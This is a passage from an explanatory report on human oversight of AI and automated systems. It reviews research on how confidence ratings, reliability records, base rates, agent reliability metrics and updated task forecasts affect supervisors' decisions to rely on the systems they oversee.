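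The best policy is to accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right, given its rating, is higher than one's own. Li and Steyvers work out how accurate someone following this policy would be. In the simplest version, the person has the same chance c of being right on every case. The AI's overall accuracy is θ, and d is the gap between its average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Then

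accuracy = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). The first part of the formula covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the correct advice they accept. AUROC is Φ(d/√2), so a larger gap d means better discrimination.

The third column below applies the formula with c set at 0.55, the participants' average accuracy before they saw any advice.

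| AI accuracy | AUROC of its ratings | Accuracy from the formula | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised people's accuracy by 11 points, although the AI was right equally often in the first four rows. The AI in the last row was right less often than the others but led to better decisions than three of them. An organisation that chose the most accurate AI could therefore end up with worse decisions. However, a person who is only guessing should accept all the advice, so in that case only the AI's accuracy matters.

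These results help explain the conflict between the pilot and vehicle experiments. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, 60% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones had the "highly confident" label, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. Li and Steyvers found only a 2-point difference in final accuracy between AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.76. The ratings for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots would have an AUROC of about 0.83 if the high and low levels were equally common.

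Weak discrimination between correct and incorrect advice may also explain why Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from showing confidence. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied gave ratings with the same weakness, so showing those ratings to a supervisor would probably help little.

Real systems often give low confidence ratings to cases that people also find hard. Li and Steyvers's experiment did not have this overlap, which favoured the ratings, because every animation had 150 dots of the most common colour and 100 of each of the others, and the researchers set the AI's accuracy and discrimination themselves.

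### What the person knows that the system does not

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied a task in which the same cases were difficult for people and the AI. Their 72 online participants predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants made a prediction, then chose between their own and the AI's. Half of them saw confidence ratings, expressed as the number of times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these ratings were well calibrated.

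Without confidence ratings, participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. With ratings, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Although designers would hope for this behaviour, it did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final predictions.

Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, even the lowest. When the AI's confidence was high, they rarely disagreed with it, so switching to its answer more often changed few of theirs. Accepting all of the AI's advice was therefore the best policy, and confidence ratings can improve on it only if the person is more accurate than the AI at some rating. With only 36 people in each half of the comparison, the experiment could also have missed a small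 benefit.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI, but this made no significant difference to how often people switched. This was a weak test of extra knowledge, because the AI was almost as accurate without marital status (83% instead of 84% on test data). A human supervisor can have far more useful information, for example when a dispatcher has just heard that a bridge is closed.

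People may also overestimate how much their own judgement adds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answers, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The AI gave no ratings for individual cases. When its answer conflicted with theirs, each extra point of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds of adopting the AI's by about 42%. A person's response to a system's rating therefore also depends on their confidence in their own answer, which, like the rating, may be badly calibrated.

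### Labels, numbers and odds

The use of only two confidence labels, which Tatasciore and colleagues list as a limitation of their study, probably doesn't explain their result. Their Recommender had only two levels of confidence, and participants knew the percentage for each, so showing percentages instead of labels would have added nothing. Zhang and colleagues used finer ratings, in tenths, and these did not improve accuracy either.

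Bartlett and McCarley tested graded signals in a task where participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with help from an automated aid. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), the aid was right 93% of the time and gave either a plain verdict or a graded one, with a number for the strength of the evidence. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, their later study, tested other formats, including percentages and odds such as 39:1. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, no type of graded signal improved people's use of the aid.

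The reason seems to be that people were inefficient at combining the aid's evidence with their own. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, compares participants' performance with several statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgements. The aid helped, but performance came closest to some of the least efficient models, whether or not the aid's signals were graded. *Leaving money on the table*, a study of 127 people, found that they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough when more reliance was warranted.

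If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could try to compensate by changing the confidence rating they see. Vodrahalli and colleagues reported in 2022 that people sometimes made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusts a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, which describes how people treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. This correction improved people's decisions. But an adjusted number is no longer the true probability, so a dispatcher could not safely compare it with a threshold.

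### Time to check

Graded alarms are the clearest case of a finer signal helping. An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high", and a graded one adds a middle state, such as "potentially too high". Tatasciore and colleagues report that Wiczorek and Manzey found better performance with graded alarms than with two-state ones.

Grading alarms can help operators decide which ones to deal with first. Suppose a plant has 100 alarms in a shift, of which 30 are real, and the operator has time to investigate 25. With a two-state alarm, the operator picks 25 without guidance and finds 7 or 8 real problems on average. If the 25 highest-graded alarms include 20 of the real ones, an operator who starts with those will find 20 in the same time. The other 10 are among the middle-grade alarms, so an operator who learns to ignore that grade will miss them.

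Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that their own labels did not help because people in the vehicle experiment had only one task, which left them more time to verify the advice. Participants in the studies that found benefits also had a manual task, so they could not verify everything and had more reason to depend on the ratings. The delivery example shows the same pattern. A dispatcher with time for only 40 checks gets 85 right by using the ratings and 77 by checking at random, a difference of 8. A dispatcher who could check everything would get 80 right that way, so the ratings add only 5.

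Other evidence counts against this explanation. In a dissertation on cockpit traffic alarms, Colcombe ran four experiments in which people also had to do a tracking or memory task. Lower alarm thresholds cause more false alarms, which made people worse at the other task. Using three alert stages instead of two did not offset this harm. A middle-grade alarm still interrupts, so a second task makes a good rating more useful but also makes reading it more disruptive. A proper test of the explanation would give the same ratings to people with and without a second task, and no experiment described here did so.

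### Ratings from several systems

Comparing ratings is harder when they come from different programs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners chosen from 16 systems. The question writers tried to write questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI partners' answers, confidence ratings and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

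Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. A randomly chosen AI partner was right 59.4% of the time, so people improved considerably on the AI's answers. The confidence ratings seem to have contributed little. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer.

| Main reason for the revision | Share of revisions | Final answer correct |
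|---|---|---|
| The AI partners agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| The AI's confidence rating | 2.2% | 52.3% |

Gor and colleagues also found that teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both AI partners agreed on a wrong one, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% figure. The reasons come from what people said aloud, and a rating can influence someone who doesn't mention it.

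The low figure for ratings is still plausible because the systems did not use the same scale. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one partner answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher AI rating did little better than chance. A supervisor who receives advice from several systems would need their ratings to be calibrated on the same kinds of cases before comparing them.

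The players also faced a decision closer to authorising a task. On questions where the first to respond could answer, a team could mute an AI partner in advance or let it answer without review. The AI partners got 29.4% of their answers to these questions wrong, and the humans 20.0%. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AI partners than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost the team points.

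When teams decided whether to mute a partner, they had no confidence rating for the next question, so they relied mainly on the partner's recent accuracy. A rating given in advance can affect this kind of decision. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to choose between their own prediction and the AI's without seeing the AI's. They too chose the AI's prediction more often when its stated confidence was high, although this did not make their final predictions more accurate.

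## What people infer from a record of past reliability

When the quiz players had to decide in advance whether to mute an AI partner, they relied on how often it had recently been right. Supervisors of all kinds do this because anyone can count successes and failures without a model of the world, but it is easy to infer too much from the count.

### How much a record proves

Suppose the doughnut truck has completed all 20 of its runs. A truck that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of doing this. Statisticians therefore give 14% as the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since any higher rate would make this record even less likely. For n runs without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1% at this confidence level.

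Records that include failures leave a range on both sides. The intervals below come from Wilson's method, a standard formula for success rates.

| Record | Observed success rate | 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87–93% |

The third row is the record on the dispatcher's screen. The observed 82% is above the 80% threshold that applies when a success gains 10 and a failure loses 40, but the system would lose about 5.5 per run on average at the low end of the interval and gain 5 at the high end. Fifty runs are too few to establish whether the true success rate is above the threshold, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many.

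All of this assumes that the next run resembles the recorded ones. Suppose the truck succeeded on 37 of 40 quiet nights and on 4 of 10 nights when the motorcycle gang was about. The combined record of 41 of 50 describes neither kind of night. If the gang is out tonight, the dispatcher should use the 4 of 10, which is more relevant but is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. Narrowing the record to similar cases always leaves less data. A software update creates the same problem, because the old runs used different software and the new version has hardly any runs.

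Developers usually measure a machine learning model's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they kept back from training. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) point out that these examples may look very different from the cases the model is used on.

### When "95% accurate" misleads

An alarm's record can give the wrong impression even when it is accurate, relevant and based on many cases. Suppose an alarm sounds for 95% of faults and 5% of normal cases, and 2% of cases are faults. In 10,000 cases, it sounds for 190 of the 200 faults and 490 of the 9,800 normal cases. Only 190 of its 680 alarms, or 28%, are real.

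The alarm is "95% accurate" in every obvious sense, since it gives the right answer for 95% of faults, 95% of normal cases and 95% of cases overall. (An alarm with a cut wire would be right 98% of the time.) To get from these figures to the chance that an alarm is real, the operator needs the base rate, which is how common faults are. If h is the share of faults that set off the alarm, f the share of normal cases that do, and b the base rate, then

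P(fault, given an alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

The same alarm gives very different results as b changes:

| Base rate of faults | Alarms that are real | Silences that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 2% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 89% | 97.8% |

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) use the first row as their example, with an airport scanner instead of the fault alarm. They suspected that earlier experiments on disclosing reliability had conflicting results because the researchers disclosed different measures of it. Bagheri and Jamieson, for instance, told people what share of faults the automation caught and found no apparent benefit. Wang and colleagues told people how likely a particular answer was to be right, and their participants relied on the device more appropriately.

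Du and colleagues compared three kinds of figure. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while a detector searched photographs from a swarm of drones. When the detector found a person, it announced "Danger". Participants could then report the threat immediately or switch to the photographs to check, which hid the steering display. Threats were present in 15 of every 50 trials. Each participant worked with both a weaker and a stronger detector, and saw only one kind of figure.

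| Figure shown | Meaning | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | Share of all the detector's answers that are right | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive values | Share of alarms that are real; share of silences that are safe | 54%; 92% | 78%; 97% |
| Detection rates | Share of threats that set off the alarm; share of safe trials that do not | 87%; 69% | 93%; 89% |

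Showing participants the detection rates produced the worst results. The next table shows how often participants left a silent detector unchecked and their average score out of 15 for both tasks.

| Figure shown | Silences left unchecked (weaker / stronger) | Total score (weaker / stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
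| Detection rates | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

People shown detection rates had significantly lower total scores than people shown either of the other figures. The three groups found threats about equally well, but the detection-rate group steered worse, apparently because they kept leaving the steering display to check photographs that almost never contained a threat. Their ratings of trust in the detector did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, so the problem would not have been found from a questionnaire alone.

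Du and colleagues take the predictive values as the standard for good behaviour. If 92% of silences are safe, people should leave about 92% of them unchecked. But people can't tell which 8% to check, so the best policy is to check all silences or none, depending on how many points a check loses them in steering. With the weaker detector, a check after a silence could gain at most 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points on average for finding a threat, while up to 10 points were available for steering. If a check lost more than 0.4 points in steering, people should have left every silence unchecked, and the group given predictive values still came closest to doing so.

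The argument also casts doubt on their conclusion that people checked too many alarms. With the weaker detector, 46% of alarms were false, and anyone who reported a false alarm without checking it gave up 5 points, so checking was often sensible.

Participants had to estimate the base rate from experience, which put the group given detection rates at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some of them might have done better if they had been told the base rate, or given counts instead of percentages. Predictive values, however, hold only where threats are as common as they were in the record. If an organisation moved the stronger detector to a site where 2% of scenes contained a threat, the share of real alarms would drop from 78% to about 14%. The detection rates would change less. A designer can therefore store those rates in the software, combine them with the local base rate,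 and show the operator the resulting predictive values.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Supervisors are often given a figure for a system's reliability before they see it work. Yin and colleagues tested how people combine such a figure with what they then observe. In their first experiment, 1,994 online participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some participants read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model answers. Halfway through the 40 cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

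Before that screen appeared, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

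It may have been reasonable for participants to keep using the stated accuracy after seeing the observed one, because 20 cases are not much evidence. A record of 16 correct out of 20 is consistent with any long-run accuracy from 58% to 92%. Yin and colleagues had measured the stated accuracies on 500 held-out cases, so someone who believed the new cases were like the old ones should have pooled the two records. For a model with a stated accuracy of 90%, that gives 466 correct out of 520, or just under 90%. The 20 results would deserve more weight if the new cases were different, but participants had no way to tell whether they were.

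A very poor record contradicts a high stated accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting only 11 of 20 cases right. In the second experiment, with 757 participants, the model got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases right. Participants who saw it get all 20 right followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. Among those who saw it get 11 right, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference.

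The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, complicates this result. Observed accuracy strongly affected how often people switched to the model's answer, but stated accuracy (50% or 90%) still mattered, even to people who had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues think the effect was easier to detect because the gap between the stated figures was wider. At least some people seem to have given weight to a stated accuracy that was very unlikely given the results they had seen.

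An exploratory analysis of the first two experiments suggests that people also compared the model's performance with their own. They tended to trust the model more after the feedback if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. That comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between two answers, but it doesn't help a dispatcher decide whether a truck is good enough to send at all.

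An incorrect description of a system's reliability can also have a lasting effect, especially if it is too low. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an automated system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when it was actually 75% reliable. Participants then worked with it for two days in one experiment and four days in another. Those told 90% perceived its reliability about correctly after the first day, but those told 60% underestimated it to the end. One possible reason is that each failure contradicts a claim of 90% but seems to confirm a claim of 60%.

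Understating a system's reliability to be safe can therefore leave a lasting false impression. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study, however, the groups used the automation in much the same way despite their different impressions of it. Yin and colleagues' participants did act on the stated figure, but they had only 20 cases and one feedback screen to compare it with, rather than days of experience. Neither result shows that people who know a system's true reliability will monitor it well. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with the 90% reliable adviser were no better at rejecting its wrong advice than those with the 65% reliable one.

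### Early and recent failures

If a system stays the same, 16 successes in 20 attempts are equally good evidence of its reliability whether the four failures came first or last. People do react to the order, however. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers' responses to automation failures, cites one experiment in which late failures damaged trust more than early ones and another that found the opposite. Differences in method may explain the conflict, since the first experiment measured trust with a questionnaire after people had finished, when the late failures were freshest in memory.

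In an experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Their trust fell significantly after both early and late errors. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which the effect of a large error on reliance depended on when the error occurred and on the algorithm's role in the decision. These results do not establish a general rule about first impressions or recent failures.

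A simple model of learning shows why recent results could dominate. After each run, a person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2, a dispatcher who thinks the truck is 90% reliable drops to 72% after one failure. Two successes in a row bring the estimate back to 82%. The latest result always has a weight of 20%, however long the record is, and the estimate is only about as precise as an average over nine runs. For a truck that really is 90% reliable, it would wander up and down with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

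Forgetting old results quickly is useful if the truck may have changed, for example after a software update. If the truck hasn't changed, this discards useful evidence and can keep the truck in the depot indefinitely. With a threshold of 80%, the dispatcher holds the truck after the one failure because the estimate is 72%, and a held truck can't produce the two successes that would correct the estimate. A written count of all the runs protects against this, because one more failure in 100 runs barely changes the overall success rate.

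### Learning to correct a system's confidence

Experience can also teach people how to interpret a system's confidence ratings. A dispatcher might notice that runs rated 85% succeed only 70% of the time, and adjust for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such corrections. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence rating could help.

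The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence. The table shows the typical rating for each pattern and how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and the end.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
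| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved significantly with all four patterns. By the end, those with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% in the last ten trials.

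Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model in which each person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and w is sensitivity, which determines how much the rating matters. A negative w means that the person takes high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial, the person updates both numbers using the rule from the dispatcher's example. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, then

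b increases by α_b × (g − v), and

w increases by α_w × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c)).

The learning rates α_b and α_w can differ after right and wrong AI answers. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI stated 90% confidence, they thought it had about an 89% chance of being right. For the overconfident pattern, the estimated learning rates after an AI error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. If a person with the average starting values had these rates, one wrong answer at 90% confidence would lower b to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI stated 90%, that person would think it had about an 82% chance of being right.

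Over the 50 trials, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to almost 3 with every pattern except the reversed one. The model matched 75% of individual judgements, so it describes the general course of learning better than it predicts individual choices.

The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they judged the AI correctly in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. With the reversed pattern, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the others. Both learners and non-learners started out expecting high confidence to be a good sign. By the end, the non-learners ignored the ratings (average sensitivity 0.01), while the learners treated high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong (−2.15).

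Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to compensate for miscalibration, designers may be able to tolerate more of it. But their experiment was unusually favourable to learning. Participants got immediate feedback on every trial and had nothing else to attend to. The ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC of about 0.998, and an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly. When the coding agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues estimated their own success, the AUROC was never above 0.64.

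An AI that is right half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 trials, which gives people many failures to learn from. A 95% reliable system would make two or three, so a supervisor would need ten times as many cases to see as many failures. The participants also could not check the AI's answers for themselves, whereas real supervisors often can. Li and Steyvers list the single short session, the immediate feedback and the lack of independent judgement as limitations.

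If an organisation has feedback on past cases, software can correct the number before the supervisor sees it. Platt scaling does this with almost the same formula as Li and Steyvers's model. It can handle a reversed signal by fitting a negative slope, and new supervisors avoid the mistakes they would make while learning to correct the number themselves.

### Records for AI agents

The record buyers of AI agents usually see is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that one score from one run cannot show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. They propose twelve additional measures covering consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety when failures occur.

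The measure of consistency in outcomes requires running each task several times. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on eight of ten tasks and always fails on the other two, while another succeeds four times out of five on every task. Both have an 80% success rate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. A supervisor can learn which two tasks not to give the first agent. The second agent might fail on any task, but trying again will often fix the failure if someone notices it and the first attempt did no damage.

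Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability by asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task, then calculating its calibration error, AUROC and Brier score. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 general-assistant tasks) and τ-bench (26 simulated airline customer-service tasks). Each agent attempted every task five times.

Reliability had improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy had risen a great deal. Outcome consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than their predecessors. Many agents could still fail when a user rephrased a request without changing its meaning.

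These measures have sampling error too. An agent that completes 20 of 26 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 89%, and repeating the same 26 tasks doesn't show how it would do on others. With five attempts per task, an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2 for consistency rather than 0. Errors in the answer key also distort the measures. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, and the agents looked better calibrated as a result, since a faulty key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

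Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into regular use. They add that the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether supervisors understand the twelve measures or make better decisions with them.

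The evaluation organisation METR's time horizons show how much the conclusion from a single record depends on the success rate required. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's first estimate of this horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

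A supervisor who needs an 80% chance of success should plan around the 27-minute horizon, though most headlines used the longer 50% figure. If the curve kept its shape, the horizon for 95% success would be only about two minutes. METR's 50% estimates have since risen to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few tasks of that length. The horizons are measured on METR's tasks, and an agent may do much worse on work with unclear goals or a codebase it has never seen.

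### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the Act classed the truck as high-risk, its instructions would have to name conditions such as fog or failed sensors.

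These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already subject to EU safety rules.

The Act does not prescribe a particular metric for every system, or require an interval or the number of cases behind a figure. A provider could correctly report either 95% or 28% as the fault alarm's accuracy, but an operator who sees only the 95% will expect far more of its alarms to be real than one who sees the 28%.

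## Updating the forecast while the task is running

The 0.85 on the dispatcher's screen is the doughnut truck's chance of success before it leaves the depot. Suppose the truck has 20 junctions to cross and its only danger is a 0.8% risk of capture at each one, which gives the 0.85. Once it has crossed ten safely, its chance of success is 0.92, even though the risk at each junction hasn't changed. If a sensor then detects the motorcycle gang and the risk rises to 5% at each remaining junction, the chance drops to 0.60. If the screen still shows 0.85, the figure is too low in the first case and far too high in the second.

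The dispatcher's threshold also changes once the truck is on the road. Before departure it was 0.8, because a success gains 10, a failure loses 40, and keeping the truck in the depot loses nothing. If the dispatcher can recall the truck at a loss of 5, it should let the truck continue only if the chance of success is above 0.7. At 0.60, continuing loses 10 on average, compared with 5 for a recall.

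A designer can give supervisors revised forecasts in four main ways.

| Policy | When the supervisor sees a new forecast | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | At any time | The supervisor misses a change, or neglects other work to watch for one |
| Alert | When confidence drops below a set level | The alert comes too late, or so often that the supervisor ignores it |
| Display on request | When the supervisor opens it | The supervisor doesn't know that there is a reason to look |
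| Reliance cue | When the supervisor seems to rely on the system too much or too little | The system misjudges what the supervisor should do |

All four need a current forecast, so the system has to decide when to recompute it.

### Recomputing after a surprise

A robot could rerun its simulations at every step, but this would waste computing power whenever nothing had changed. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose a cheaper method called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA). It uses the generalised outcome assessment of Israelsen and colleagues and adds a fast test that decides when to repeat it:

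1. Before the task, the robot simulates it many times with its world model.
2. For each future step, it stores the probabilities of what it expects to observe, such as the number of craters in view.
3. It computes a first forecast from the same simulations and reports it to the operator.
4. At each step of the real task, it compares its observations with the stored predictions and calculates a Surprise Index for each observed quantity.
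5. If the lowest index is at or below a threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new forecast. Otherwise it carries on.

The Surprise Index of an observation e is the total probability of all the outcomes that were less likely than e:

SI(e) = sum of p(x) over all outcomes x with p(x) < p(e).

An index of 0 is the most surprising. Here is an invented prediction for one step:

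| Craters in view | Predicted probability | Surprise Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 |

Conlon and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05. At that threshold, three or four craters would trigger a new forecast in this example, but two would not. The test is fast because the robot only has to look up and add stored probabilities. It also detects conditions that are better than predicted, such as no craters when the forecast was for many.

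A higher threshold helps the robot catch more changes but also causes more needless reassessments. Even if the model is right, the robot will see three or four craters 6% of the time, so it will reassess needlessly about twice in 30 checks. With a threshold of 0.005, only four craters would trigger a reassessment, and needless ones would drop to about one in 100 checks. If falling debris has raised the probability of three craters to 40% and of four to 20%, the robot will detect the change on 60% of checks with the higher threshold and 20% with the lower one. If the checks are independent, it has a 6% chance of missing the change three times in a row with the higher threshold and a 51% chance with the lower one.

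A needless report takes up the operator's attention as well as the computing power used to reassess the forecast. ET-GOA reports every new forecast, but a designer could have the robot recompute after each surprise and notify the operator only if the new figure would change a decision. The test can also miss gradual change because it judges each observation separately. Ten independent readings in a row with an index of 0.1 would together be overwhelming evidence against the model, but none would trigger a reassessment.

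Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three destinations. Craters could break the robot, and dust disturbed its sensors and movements. The robot attempted 100 deliveries in each condition. When the obstacles stayed where its map showed them, it did equally well with the initial forecast alone and with ET-GOA, and better with either than when it chose destinations at random. When the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map, the robot made significantly more deliveries with ET-GOA. In a second experiment, the robot's reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

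The robot chose its own destinations in these tests, so they don't show whether updates help a human supervisor. The tests also favoured the method, because the robot's model matched the simulated world except for obstacles the robot had not yet seen. A surprise can reveal that a model is wrong, but rerunning the same model may repeat the error. This would happen with a truck that can simulate only a gang that chases.

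### Cars that show their uncertainty

Much of the evidence on how people use changing forecasts comes from driving simulators. Many of these studies concern conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and drivers may do something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments from 2013. Beller and colleagues displayed a simple drawing of an uncertain face in unclear situations, which increased the time to collision, the time left before the car would hit an obstacle if nothing changed. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than other drivers but still took over faster.

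*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the face display increased trust and the bar display reduced it. Helldin and colleagues argued that the lower trust better matched the car's actual ability.

Kunze and colleagues measured a wider range of effects. Their 34 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulated car on a motorway while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog of varying density made the car's sensors less reliable. For one group, the instrument panel showed the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat, from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and flashed red at each increase. At the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and the car signalled for the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit the vehicle.

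| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |

Drivers with the display took over more safely and smoothly by statistically significant margins, but not significantly faster. They had also answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze the simulation to test their awareness of the traffic.

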